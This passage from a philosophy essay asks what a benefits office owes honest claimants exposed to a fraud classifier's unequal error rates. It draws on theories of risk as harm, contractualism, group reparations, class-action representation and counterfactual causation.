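Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposure to risk is itself a harm. In Rowe's account of the argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and leaves them worse off. Other things being equal, we would all prefer not to face a chance of harm, and it is bad for us when others frustrate our preferences.

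Critics have asked which preferences count. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry pointed out that if actual preferences count, somebody may not mind a risk or may even like it. John Oberdiek objected that if the preferences people would have with full information count, the risk disappears, because a fully informed person knows whether the harm will happen. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks defenders of Finkelstein's view can answer both objections. They can say that a risk doesn't harm someone who doesn't mind it, and that a person can know everything about her situation beforehand without knowing how it will turn out. Bowen still concludes that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most.

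Rowe objects that nobody can say when the harm takes place. In one of his examples, Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting unawares on a park bench, and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun will fire if the machine draws number 13. There is no risk before she starts the machine, and none once a ball is out, because by then the matter is settled. Any harm from the risk would therefore have to occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, though stopping it would be worth something if the tumbling itself harmed Adam.

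The objection is even stronger for the classifier, where no perfect predictor is needed. The program gives the same output every time for the same file, so anyone with access could have run it on a cleared claimant's file the day before and seen that she was safe. A friend who knew only the 6% rate might have paid up to €180 (6% of €3,000) to keep her out of the run, but would have paid nothing after seeing the output. The 6% is a frequency, and Adler (2003) similarly argued in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in that sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if these require harm.

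Oberdiek thinks that risks harm people by reducing their options. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that autonomy requires enough acceptable options to choose between. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam loses the option of using the path safely. Oberdiek counts this loss as a harm, though not a material one.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, objects with the case of a gunman who fires at a person in a coma. The shot takes away no option the victim could have used, yet firing it still matters morally. A survivor of an attempted murder also wouldn't say that the trouble was losing the option of stepping to the left. Rowe adds that a trap is physically present on a path, whereas risk as Oberdiek understands it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a belief cannot make a path unsafe.

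Oberdiek's account fits the classifier better than it fits the gunman. Honest people with steady earnings ran a 1% risk of a false flag, and those with irregular earnings 11%. A claimant who left a steady job for short shifts would have multiplied her risk by eleven without knowing it. A rule in a program took away a safe option she would otherwise have had, and such a rule is more like a trap than a belief. But claimants in group B lost the same option. So the account may explain a complaint about the classifier, but not why members of group A should have more to complain about, unless they had fewer steady jobs to choose from.

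Placani's own argument appeals to dignity. People have an interest in not being the target of someone else's attempt to harm them, and an attempt made without their consent sets back this interest at once, even if no injury follows. Heidi Hurd had argued that it is circular to call a risk of harm a harm, since the risk must be a risk of something else. Placani replies that there are two harms, the disrespect shown in the act and the injury it may lead to.

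Placani limits the argument to people who intend harm, and leaves open how far it extends to people who are reckless or negligent. The office did not intend to flag anybody honest. Perhaps the argument could extend to an office that knew about the 6% and the 2% and carried on because group A seemed unlikely to make trouble. Rowe objects to this too. Suppose Beth aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing she has loaded one live round when she has loaded a blank. She insults his dignity as much as if the round were live, but he is in no danger. If anything harms him, it is the insult, which can occur without a real risk.

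*On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) concludes that risk can harm people only through its consequences, such as distress, and only in a narrow range of cases. Bowen also distinguishes a risk from its consequences. In Bowen's example, a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, who hears about it the next morning, becomes afraid and perhaps moves out. The housemate's losses are real, but they result from learning about the risk.

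A claimant in A might likewise turn down a week's work, or stop claiming, after reading about the error rates in a newspaper. The office should count these losses. But they depend on what people believe, so a false rumour of a 6% rate would cause the same losses in group B. Most of the 9,400 also suffered no such loss.

### A wrong without a harm

According to Placani, Perry allows that a risk might be a wrong but denies that it can be a harm. This seems right in the case of Beth's drive home. It is difficult to say which risks are wrongs, since people impose small ones on each other all day.

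Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts from the simple proposal that everybody has a right not to have others put them at risk of harm. Making toast carries a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, so the proposal implies that people infringe their neighbours' rights whenever they make toast. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts this, and adds that an infringement is permissible if there are strong enough reasons for the act, but if wanting toast is a strong enough reason, the right must be very weak.

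Limiting the right to risks above a threshold does not help. Someone could play Russian roulette on a sleeper with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk of death would be below one in 500,000, but this would hardly excuse the act. Or someone could dump a toxic chemical in a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, rather than in a pond where one neighbour would face a one-in-a-thousand risk. The risk to each person from the river might fall below the threshold, even though somebody will more likely than not be harmed.

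Smith suggests that the right concerns what would be normal rather than probable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation. If a toaster killed the neighbour, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the revolver killed the sleeper, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere. So the sleeper runs a high risk in this sense, however many revolvers there were, and the neighbour does not.

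On this view, developers who excuse some errors as inevitable are supporting the complaint against them. If a wrong flag needs no explanation beyond the ordinary working of the classifier, it is a normal outcome of using the classifier, and every honest claimant who could be flagged in this way runs a high risk in Smith's sense. It is a stretch to apply the idea to €3,000, since Smith has injury and death in mind, and the office has a better reason for what it does than the person in the toast example.

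Even if the idea applies, it gives group A no special grievance. A wrong flag is as normal at a rate of 2% as at 6%, so the 10,000 honest people in B would have the same right as those in A. To say that the office treated A worse, we have to go back to probabilities, which Smith accepts as another legitimate way to measure risk.

### Prospects and outcomes

Another way to decide which risks are wrongs is to ask who could reasonably object to them. Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and they may not add up many small burdens to outweigh one person's large burden. Roughly, we should find the strongest objection any individual has to each principle, then choose the principle for which that objection is weakest.

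Contractualists disagree about how to measure an objection when people face risks. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible loss by its improbability. Ex post contractualists consider how things turn out and do not discount the objections of those who are harmed.

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a case of Johann Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, so ex ante contractualists can choose it, as most people would. Ex post contractualists apparently must choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg.

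Other cases favour the ex post view. In one, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains a single mine. Only one villager can remove it, and doing so will give her pneumonia. Hitting the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of hitting it. On an ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is therefore only a tenth as strong as hers, so she may leave the mine in place, even though someone is certain to be seriously injured.

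The benefits office faces a similar choice if it could replace the classifier with manual checks of every claim. Suppose these checks would prevent every wrong flag but delay everyone's payments, costing each honest claimant €200 in overdraft and late-rent fees. Whether anyone can reasonably reject the classifier depends on which complaint we compare with the €200 loss.

| Honest claimant, described as | Chance of a wrong flag | Expected loss |
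|---|---|---|
| A member of group B | 2% | €60 |
| A member of group A | 6% | €180 |
| An irregular earner in either group | 11% | €330 |
| Someone whose file will score above the threshold | 100% | €3,000 |
| Someone whose file will score below it | 0% | €0 |

If we know only which group people belong to, everyone has better prospects with the classifier than with the delay. On an ex ante view, nobody could reject the classifier, even though members of A stand to lose three times as much as members of B. If we also look at earnings, which the office has on file, the 6,000 irregular earners in the two groups can reject it.

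Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, treats the whole dispute as one about whose complaints count. Steuwer discusses cases devised by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which a government can avert a disaster either in a way that causes one known man to lose a leg or in a way that endangers forty million Californians. In one case, a dust cloud will kill exactly one of the Californians, the one with a genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this is, but a particular person already faces certain death, not a one-in-forty-million chance of it. In another case, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim by a truly random process, so nobody's death is certain before the wheel spins.

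Steuwer calls the victim of the dust doomed and the victim of the wheel luckless. The doomed person has a full complaint, but the luckless person's complaint is discounted by the odds because she had a real chance of escaping.

An ordinary classifier works like the dust, because the files and the threshold determine the flags. "The honest claimant whose file scores above the threshold" therefore describes particular people before the office runs the program. On Steuwer's view, each of the 600, and each of the 200 in B, could then object to a loss of €3,000 that was certain. The same reasoning gives the 9,400 no complaint, because they were never at risk in the relevant sense. They would have had a complaint, though a discounted one, if the office had picked people by a truly random lottery.

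On Steuwer's view, the office cannot avoid this result by pointing to the day it signed the contract, when claimants' earnings could still change, because running the program is a later step that must itself be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. Frick, by contrast, would discount the complaints if it were impossible or too burdensome to find out who will lose. The office could run the program in advance to see whom it flags, but it would need the manual checks to learn which of those people were honest.

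On the usual ex post view, too, only people who lose money have a complaint. One of Steuwer's objections to this view is that what it permits depends on the size of the population. Suppose the errors in A were truly random, each honest person had an independent 6% risk of being wrongly flagged, and a village office had only one honest claimant from A. The complaint of whoever turns out worst off, discounted by its improbability, is then €180. This is less than €200, so the office may use the classifier. With two such claimants, the chance that the classifier wrongly flags at least one is 11.6%. The discounted complaint rises to about €349, so the office may no longer use the classifier, even though the first claimant's risk is still 6%.

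Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches. He judges principles by how they turned out, but lets people object to the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. If someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger can object to the risk even if the gun does not fire. If it does fire, the stranger also has a much stronger objection to being shot. In the benefits office, the 9,400 would have a weak complaint about the risk, and the 600 would have both that complaint and a much stronger one about the harm.

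This fits the idea that the office owes something to everyone it exposed and more to the people it misclassified. But Suikkanen leaves open how much weight a risk should have, and says we can set that weight to match what we already believe about particular cases. So under his theory the 9,400 can have a complaint, but the theory doesn't settle whether the office owes them a letter or a payment.

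Holm and Loi, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, apply contractualism to algorithms. They propose that subjecting a person to an algorithmic decision imposes a risk of misclassification, and that this is wrong if the person could reasonably reject the risk. They measure the risk as the harm multiplied by its probability, and they interpret the COMPAS dispute in these terms. On their proposal, an error rate can matter even to people who are classified correctly, and it matters less when an error would do them little harm.

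The proposal still depends on using the right probability. Holm and Loi's example is the chance that a loan applicant will default, given that the algorithm has classed the applicant as low-risk. Like the 20% in Long's grading example, this probability applies to people who already have a label. An honest claimant's risk of being wrongly flagged is instead the false positive rate, which, as the table shows, varies with how we describe her.

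### People who never knew, were guilty or were better off

Most of the 9,400 will never learn that the classifier existed. If risks mattered only through their effects, the office could meet its obligations to these people by keeping quiet, and a journalist who published the error rates would be the one who hurt them. That conclusion is hard to accept, but Bowen and Maheshwari can avoid it because they deny only that harm explains in general why it is wrong to impose a risk. Contractualists can avoid it too because, as Steuwer stresses, they ask whether an act is justifiable to a person, which doesn't depend on whether she ever complains.

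A claimant in group A who was cheating could not suffer a false positive, but the office didn't know he was cheating when it ran the program on his file. He is like Adam in front of the revolver with the blank. Given what the office knew, it may have put him at risk of a false accusation, but one was not actually possible. He has no complaint if the complaint is about the risk, but if it is about contempt for people in group A, he has as much of a complaint as anyone else in the group.

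Defining the risk as the chance of being flagged if innocent doesn't help, because we can also ask what that chance would have been for him had he been innocent. It seems best to leave him out of the population exposed to false positives and to treat any contempt as a separate wrong.

The classifier may also have improved on what came before. Suppose that caseworkers used to flag 15% of honest claimants wrongly, whatever their group or earnings. The classifier has then lowered everyone's risk, though less in A than in B. On the account of harm that Bowen adopts, an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Even if risk were a harm, the 9,400 could not show that the classifier harmed them, because they would have run a higher risk without it. The caseworkers might not have flagged some of the 600, but the 600 are complaining about being flagged,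 not about the risk.

Whether the 9,400 can object depends on what else the office could have done. Suppose it could have used the model that Lazar and Stone's principle favoured, with error rates of 3% in A and 2.5% in B. An honest member of A has an expected loss of €180 under the present model. Under the alternative, her expected loss would be €90, and that of an honest member of B would be €75. On an ex ante view that assesses each person's risk by her group's error rate, she can reject the present model, because the strongest objection to the alternative is only half as strong as hers. She cannot reject it if no better model or procedure was available. Her complaint is therefore that the office exposed her to more risk than it could justify, and the gap between 6% and 2% is a reason to suspect that it did.

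### What the exposed can ask for

The risk did not harm the 9,400, but the office may have wronged them if it could have used a safer system. They can therefore ask, without first proving a loss, why it accepted a 6% error rate. If the office answers that nothing better was available, they may have to accept that explanation.

They can also ask the office to stop using the system or to repair it. This request is strongest before the next run, when nobody can yet identify the honest people whom the classifier will flag, so only the claimants exposed to the risk can object. On Steuwer's view, the full complaint belongs to those among them who will be wrongly flagged, whoever they are. Other ex ante contractualists would say that each claimant can object to her own prospects. The office has a reason to stop on either view.

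A payment is harder to justify. McCarthy has argued that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they cause no harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this theory against Perry and Arthur Ripstein, who had criticised similar ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law. In the benefits office, the natural price of the risk is €180 for each honest member of A. For 10,000 people this comes to €1.8 million, the same amount the 600 lost. But each of the 600 would still be €2,820 short, while the 9,400 who lost nothing would receive nearly €1.7 million in total. If the office also repaid the 600 in full, it would pay for the same errors twice.

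Paying people for risk makes most sense when nobody can find out who was harmed. The office can find the 600, so it should repay them. It might still send the others a small sum to acknowledge that it treated them badly. Dutch payments to students whom inspectors only visited come close to this, though a visit is more than a risk. The sum would be a token, since none of these arguments determines an amount. Whether a court would award anything for a risk without a loss is a separate question.

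Exposure doesn't entitle anyone to the €3,000, or to the correction of a record that was never wrong. The office also exposed the 10,000 honest members of group B, so exposure doesn't distinguish group A from group B. A member of A can complain that her risk was higher than it needed to be, but that complaint would be just as serious if everyone in B had faced the same risk. If the inequality itself is a further wrong, her own risk can't explain why.

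## Whether a group can be owed something its members are not

If the inequality between groups A and B is a wrong in itself, perhaps the complaint about it belongs to group A as a whole and not to anyone in it. But saying that the office owes something to group A can mean either that it owes something to each of the 10,000 honest claimants or that it owes the group something it doesn't owe to any member.

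A group can sometimes be owed something that its members are not. A builder who carelessly burns down a chess club's clubhouse owes the club a new one, but no member can demand a share of the building, even on leaving the club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* describes a political example, Thomas Jefferson's proposal to free the slaves, deport them and set them up as a "free and independent people". Whatever his motives, the proposal treated them as a nation. A nation that others have kept from governing itself needs a territory, which nobody can give to individuals one at a time.

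Group A has no membership list, treasurer or territory. In the 1970s philosophers debated whether society could owe reparation to a group like that, and they had black Americans in mind.

### Reparation to individuals or to groups

In 1969 the activist James Forman interrupted a Sunday service in New York to demand that white churches and synagogues pay $500 million for centuries of exploitation. According to Forrester's *Reparations, History and the Origins of Global Justice*, he wanted a land bank, a university, publishing houses and a strike fund rather than payments to individuals, which was how West Germany had compensated survivors of Nazi persecution. The philosopher Hugo Bedau defended the demand in 1972, though he expected many people to find the idea of a debt to black America as a single body unworkable.

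A narrower dispute, which ran in the journal *Analysis* from 1972 to 1976, started from a puzzle about preferential hiring. If skin colour is morally irrelevant, employers were wrong to treat black applicants worse because of it, but then it seems equally wrong to treat them better because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* lists the contributions.

James Nickel, whose short note had started the exchange, described the positions in 1974. J. L. Cowan thought that people are entitled to special help because they have suffered a wrong, and that race entitles nobody to anything. On this view, reparations for black people are reparations for "wronged individuals who happen to be black", which removes the puzzle.

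Paul Taylor held that the group itself has a claim. Nunn sets out Taylor's argument in *Reverse Discrimination*. When discrimination based on a morally insignificant characteristic, such as skin colour, is part of a pervasive social practice and not just the work of a few bigots, the practice gives that characteristic moral significance. The society therefore owes reparation to the group that shares the characteristic. Michael Bayles also held that a group wronged as a group has a claim.

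This also solves the puzzle, but it may not show that the group itself is owed anything. Skin colour may have become significant only because it shows whom the practice probably wronged. Cowan could accept that and still compensate only individuals. Taylor also needs the premise that the practice wronged the group itself, which is more plausible for some practices than for others. A law that bars a people from voting insults all of them, including those who never wanted to vote. The office's classifier does not single out group A in that way, even if it works badly for the group's members.

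Nunn agreed that institutional injustice in some sense demands institutional compensation, but he complained that Taylor hadn't made either term reasonably clear. He also thought a society that applied Taylor's argument consistently would be more likely to perpetuate discrimination than to end it. Presumably this is because a programme that favours people by skin colour is itself a social practice, so the people it disadvantages could demand reparation in turn.

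Nunn and Alan Goldman both concluded that reparation should go only to the individuals who had suffered a wrong. They reasoned that reparation repairs a wrong, so someone who has suffered none has no claim to it, and that belonging to a group doesn't prove that a particular person has suffered one.

Nickel tried to justify programmes for groups without relying on groups having claims. He separated a programme's justifying basis, which is the reason for having it, from its administrative basis, which is the rule officials use to pick recipients. The justifying basis for favouring black job applicants is that individuals suffered discrimination. But if each applicant had to prove this before a court or a special board, the cost and difficulty would be so great that few would receive anything. Being black correlates highly with having suffered discrimination, so officials can use race as the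 administrative basis. Some people will then receive benefits they don't deserve, which is unjust to the white applicants who lose out, but far more of the deserving will receive something.

The benefits office could use such a rule. Suppose it flagged 900 claimants in group A, 600 honest and 300 fraudulent, and only 60 of the honest ones still have the wage slips to prove it. Refunding everyone it flagged would pay 300 people who are owed nothing, while requiring proof would leave 540 honest claimants without the €3,000 each is owed. On Nickel's reasoning, the blanket refund is probably the lesser injustice.

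Goldman answered in 1975 that preferential hiring systematically gives the most benefit to those who deserve it least. Employers who favour black applicants still choose the best qualified among them, and these tend to be the people whom discrimination has held back least. The high correlation between race and past injustice doesn't justify the policy, because employers pick from the part of the group where the correlation is weakest.

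The same thing could happen if the office tried to make amends by reserving 100 jobs for honest claimants in group A. Applicants with steady work histories would probably get most of them. Only 1% of the honest steady earners were wrongly flagged, so if steady earners took all 100 jobs, about one would go to someone who had been wrongly flagged. A lottery among the 10,000 would do better, giving jobs to about six wrongly flagged people.

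Goldman's answer works against hiring preferences but not against every administrative rule. The lawyer Boris Bittker, who made a legal case for black reparations in 1973, proposed to pay people who had attended a segregated school. That test is fairly easy to apply and closely matches the wrong being compensated. The blanket refund also avoids the objection, since nobody has to compete for it. But even if Nickel is right about such rules, his view gives the group itself no claim, because officials use the group only as a convenient way to find individuals who are owed something.

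### Practices that lower a group's standing

The legal scholar Owen Fiss gave groups a larger role in a 1976 article on the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Fiss rejected the view that the clause only requires officials to treat like cases alike. According to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, his "group disadvantaging principle" would have courts prohibit laws that cause status harm to disadvantaged groups by worsening their standing in society.

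The two readings often lead to the same conclusion. Driver (2024) points out that racially separate schools both classified students by race and perpetuated racism by suggesting that black people were inferior. In the case of the benefits office, the readings lead to different conclusions. If the office's classifier doesn't use group membership, the office has classified nobody as a member of A, and a ban on classification gives no ground for complaint. Such a ban might also stop the office from setting a separate threshold for A to reduce the error rate. Under Fiss's principle, the complaint depends on whether wrongly flagging three times as many people in A makes a disadvantaged group worse off in society, and a separate threshold that prevented this would be easier to defend.

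This explains why error rates of 6% in a disadvantaged group and 2% elsewhere might be worse than 6% everywhere, which no member's own risk could explain. It also makes the answer depend on much more than the classifier. In *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, Fiss attributes a group's continued subjugation to policies in all areas of life, including schools, jobs, housing and voting. Page (2022), in *Reparations for White Supremacy*, similarly distinguishes reparation for a single episode from reparation for injustices repeated against a group over time. If the benefits run was an isolated blunder, refunding the 600 and repairing the classifier may be enough. If it followed decades of official mistreatment of group A, those steps would address only the latest part of the wrong.

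American courts did not follow Fiss. Within weeks of Fiss's article, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* that a racially disproportionate impact alone does not make a law unconstitutional (Campos 2008, *Subordination and the Fortuity of Our Circumstances*). Critics have asked which groups the principle protects. Boston Review lists the elderly, the disabled, gays and lesbians, and the poor as uncertain cases.

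Campos tries to avoid the problem by replacing groups with social positions. Campos holds that people are subordinated when society assigns them a position that they can hardly leave and that should not affect their prospects in life. The state then has to act because the position exists, whether or not the state created it. That would give the office's government a reason to help group A even if the classifier made no errors, so we can't use it to determine what the office owes for its errors.

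### Sets of people that exist only in the data

Fiss had in mind groups whose members explain who they are partly by their membership, and who gain or lose status as the group does. People who happen to arrive at the same street corner at the same moment are not a group in this sense.

A classifier can err more often about people who have little else in common. Suppose a benefits office uses one that wrongly flags 6% of honest claimants who file after midnight from an old phone, and 2% of other honest claimants. The midnight claimants have never met and have no name for themselves, and nobody outside the office treats them as a kind of person.

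*Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* raises the similar question of why the law should treat discrimination by race or sex as more serious than discrimination by the first letter of a surname. The principle that everyone deserves equal treatment as an individual can't explain this, since governments often classify people legitimately, as when they forbid children to drive. A theory concerned with unjust hierarchies can explain it, because race and sex, unlike initials, mark such hierarchies.

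The midnight claimants have no social standing as a group that the classifier could lower, so Fiss's principle gives them no group claim. Taylor's argument doesn't either, because no pervasive practice has made filing late at night a ground for mistreatment. But each of them can complain about being exposed to an avoidable risk, and each one who is misclassified has lost €3,000, just like any other misclassified claimant.

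This could change if the office passed its flags to banks and landlords, and they turned away people with the same pattern of behaviour. The midnight claimants would then have a common position in society and a reason to organise. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young (2011) agrees with Fiss that we have to think about status harm in terms of social groups, but finds his concept of a group "too naturalistic and reifying", or too much like a thing found in nature. Her criticism fits the midnight claimants well, because institutions would have made them into a group.

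Even if A is a social group with a long history, the 10,000 honest claimants are only some of its members, those to whom the office happened to apply its classifier. The whole group might contain 200,000 people, including children who will first claim a benefit in ten years. If the disparity lowered the group's standing, it did so for all of them. A claim based on standing therefore belongs to far more people than those the office exposed to the risk of error.

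### Harm to people the classifier never scored

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, explains what is bad about such disparities without saying that groups have claims. On his definition, a system indirectly treats a group differently if it ignores membership but uses something that correlates with it, as height correlates with sex. He argues that this is bad when and because it causes harm. He sees no value in equal error rates for their own sake, since an office can achieve them by making more mistakes about the better-served group. Our office could equalize its rates by wrongly flagging another 400 people in group B, which would help nobody in A.

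If the office could train a model with fewer errors in A and no more in B, the extra errors in A are clearly a harm. The case is harder if the office can only move errors from one group to the other, say by wrongly flagging 400 people in each, which would leave the total at 800. If the same number of people lose out either way, it is hard to see how the uneven split causes harm. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection.

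His first reply is that the same error hurts some people more than others. Suppose members of A have fewer savings, so losing €3,000 costs them another €1,000 in loans and late fees, while it costs members of B another €200. The total cost is then €3.04 million under the present split and €2.88 million under the even split. Group membership matters here only because it correlates with savings.

The other reply concerns harms that come from the unequal treatment itself. In Thomsen's example, a hospital uses an algorithm to diagnose cancer in the majority but tosses a coin for the minority. If this becomes known, people in the minority will reasonably feel humiliated, and others may take the practice as evidence that the groups really differ. Stigma, distrust and loss of self-esteem can then affect minority members who were never patients. Thomsen thinks indirect differential treatment can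 have the same effects. A landlord who reads that the office flags more people in group A might conclude that its members cheat, and refuse a flat to someone who has never claimed a benefit.

So the 9,400, and people outside the population, may have a complaint that isn't about the risk of error. But each of them suffers the stigma personally, so they don't need a group claim. The stigma also depends largely on publicity, so the office could prevent much of it by hiding its error rates. This is less of a problem for Fiss's principle, because €1.2 million in excess losses makes group A poorer whether or not anybody hears about it.

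### Redress for one person and redress for everyone

Refunds and corrections of decisions are divisible, because the office can give them to one claimant and not another, and each claimant can accept or refuse. Other redress is indivisible, because the office has to give it to everyone or to no one. Repairing the classifier or monitoring its error rates protects everyone the office scores, and a public apology or published explanation reaches all of group A at once.

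A person can claim a remedy even if it can only be given to her whole group. Suppose a factory poisons a well that twenty households share. Each household has a right to clean water, although the factory can't clean the well for one without cleaning it for all. We don't need to suppose that the street has a further claim of its own. In the same way, each honest claimant who faces an avoidable risk can demand in her own right that the office repair the classifier, even though the office can satisfy her only by satisfying the others too.

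In this sense, "owed to the population" means more than a list of separate debts, even if the population is not a creditor in the way a chess club is. The difference matters when someone waives a claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, John Locke held that the right to reparation belongs only to the injured party, who alone can waive it. A misclassified claimant can cancel the office's debt to her by telling it to keep her €3,000, but she can't release it from repairing the classifier, because thousands of others have the same claim to that repair.

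Redress that cannot be divided among a group's members may still benefit them unequally. McCarthy's *Coming to Terms with Our Past* describes lawsuits that seek contributions from companies and governments to collective funds, meant to address the remaining effects of slavery and segregation. Bittker had warned that individual payments might do little in the long term, but also that some members might find it harder than others to use public goods. For example, an advice centre for group A in the capital would be of little use to members in distant villages.

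### A well-off member who lost nothing

Suppose the office sets aside €3 million and pays €300 to each of the 10,000 honest claimants in group A. A well-paid engineer in A who claims only child benefit, and whom the classifier cleared, gets €300. A misclassified person in A also gets €300, which covers a tenth of their loss, and a misclassified person in B gets nothing.

Real reparations programmes can raise the same problem. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) cites a survey in which 70% of upper-income black American adults said that their ancestors were enslaved, compared with 53% of those with lower incomes. The course notes say that educated people are more likely to have traced their ancestry, but conclude that some reparations schemes would pay a meaningful number of reasonably well-off people. In Forrester's account, the political scientist Cedric Johnson objects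 more broadly that reparations claims assume a single "black community" and obscure its class divisions.

The case against paying the engineer the €300 is that she lost nothing. Her salary would be a good reason not to pay her if the aim were to reduce poverty, but not if the aim is reparation. Someone who wrecks a rich person's car has to pay for it, and the office would owe the engineer €3,000 if it had wrongly flagged her.

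Taylor might reply that the office is paying the group, and that this member is only one of the people through whom it pays. But if the debt is to the group, the office need not pay members equally and could give the money to those who lost most. Nickel's reasoning would support paying her only if the office could not find the misclassified people at reasonable cost, and it has their files. She would also benefit from a repaired classifier, but nobody has reason to object, because leaving her out would save nothing.

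### Who may speak for the group

The 10,000 are not a forum in Bovens's sense, so somebody has to receive the office's account on their behalf. Advocacy groups may know best what to ask, but they cannot impose formal penalties, and most members of A may never have chosen them. A regulator might be able to demand the files and order a repair, but it acts for the whole public, including taxpayers who gain from cheap fraud control. Members of A can vote for legislators, but a small group is easy to outvote. A court can bind the office, but only if someone brings a case, and it mostly considers the questions the parties raise.

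Hearing and criticising an explanation binds no member of the group, so an advocate can do it without everyone's consent, and several forums can do it at once. A representative needs more authority to give up a member's claim. Locke thought that a magistrate could waive a criminal's punishment for the public good, but not the satisfaction due to the person injured. On this view, a minister could drop a fine against the office but could not settle the 600 refunds for half the amount owed.

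The office should not choose the representative either. Martin Delany and other black nationalists wanted a territory where black Americans could govern themselves, but they rejected the American Colonization Society's offer of Liberia because they believed the society's real aim was to serve slaveholders by removing free black people from the country.

American class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people, show how much the interests of a group's representatives can differ from those of its members. Morrison (2012) observes that in virtually all of them the class's lawyers acted as the client, because the named plaintiff generally had only a small stake and could rarely challenge them on whether a settlement was good enough. Wolfman and Morrison (2018), in *Representing the Unrepresented in Class Actions Seeking Monetary Relief*, argue that the rules do too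 little for members whose interests differ from those of the lawyers and named plaintiffs.

Sometimes even the named plaintiffs object to a class settlement. In *Kincade v. General Tire and Rubber Co*, Paris Kincade, a named plaintiff, valued his own claim at $75,000 and asked for a separate trial. Nine people, including three named plaintiffs, spoke against the settlement at a hearing, but the judge still found it fair. In a case before the California Supreme Court, an objector complained that the trial court had refused her a modest sum to poll class members on what they wanted, despite more than 300 objections.

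A poll would not always help. In *Murray v. McDonald*, an objector to a $14 million settlement with the meal-kit company HelloFresh argued that three subgroups had materially different claims, some valuable and others nearly worthless, and that no single team of lawyers could bargain for all three.

Group A is similarly divided. Manual checks, at €200 a claimant, would suit its 5,000 irregular earners. But its 5,000 steady earners can expect to lose only €30 each to wrong flags, so they have reason to keep the classifier. Anyone who demands manual checks on behalf of group A therefore represents the interests of only half its members.

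This hardly matters for refunds, because each claimant can decide about her own money. The office may also be able to divide some remedies that look indivisible. It could let each claimant choose between the classifier and a slower manual check, so neither half of the group would have to accept the other's choice. But the threshold has to be the same for everyone the classifier scores under the same rule, so somebody will have to set it over the objections of some members of A.

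## Whether a person was misclassified because of group membership

A claimant in group A who wants her own €3,000 back doesn't need anyone to speak for the group. But she may also want to say that she lost the money because she belongs to A. Cooper and colleagues assume this kind of link when they describe p's harm. They do note that a fault can affect a whole community while evidence of harm appears only in one person's case. The claimant in A also has the opposite problem, because the disparity appears only in figures for 20,000 people and she has to connect it to her own case.

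Saying that A happened because of B usually means that A would not have happened without B. Courts use a slightly wider test. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, they count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. On either test, the claimant has to specify what "without B" means.

### Three comparisons

She might mean that the classifier would have cleared her if she had belonged to group B. If the groups just happen to differ in earnings, this is false for all 600 misclassified people in A, because the classifier uses earnings, not membership, and would have flagged the same file in either group. If instead discrimination by employers kept 4,000 of A's irregular earners out of steady work, membership made the difference for roughly 400 people. The classifier wrongly flagged about 440 of the 4,000, and would have flagged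 only about 40 if they had had steady earnings. But nobody knows which of the irregular earners would have found steadier work.

She might instead mean that the classifier would have cleared her if the office had removed the disparity. Whether this is true depends on how the office removed it. Wrongly flagging more people in B would have spared nobody in A, while splitting the 800 errors evenly between the groups would have spared about 200 of the 600 people wrongly flagged in A.

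Even if the office had lowered A's rate to 2%, which people it spared would have depended on the method. Raising the threshold for A until only 200 honest claimants scored above it would have spared the 400 wrongly flagged claimants with the lowest scores, and the office could have named them. Training a new model on better data would probably have spared a different set of people. So the excess errors correspond to particular people only once somebody has chosen a repair.

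Or she might mean that she would have kept her money if the office had never used the classifier. If the office had paid every claim unchecked, all 600 would have kept theirs. If it had kept the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged 15% of honest claimants, and their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they would have flagged about 90 of the 600 and spared 510. They would likewise have spared about 170 of the 200 in group B. This comparison can show that a claimant lost her money because the office used the classifier, but it can't show that she lost it because of her group membership.

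Cooper and colleagues seem to be comparing p with the same person outside P. To decide what the office owes, it is usually better to ask what would have happened without the disparity. The office chose a classifier that erred three times as often in A as in B, but it did not choose the claimant's group or her employer. On Feinberg's account, people are responsible for a harm only if the faulty part of their conduct caused it. Tolerating an avoidable gap in error rates may have been a fault, but checking for fraud probably was not.

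### The excess fraction

The simplest estimate of how many errors are due to the gap is the excess fraction:

excess fraction = (p1 − p0)/p1

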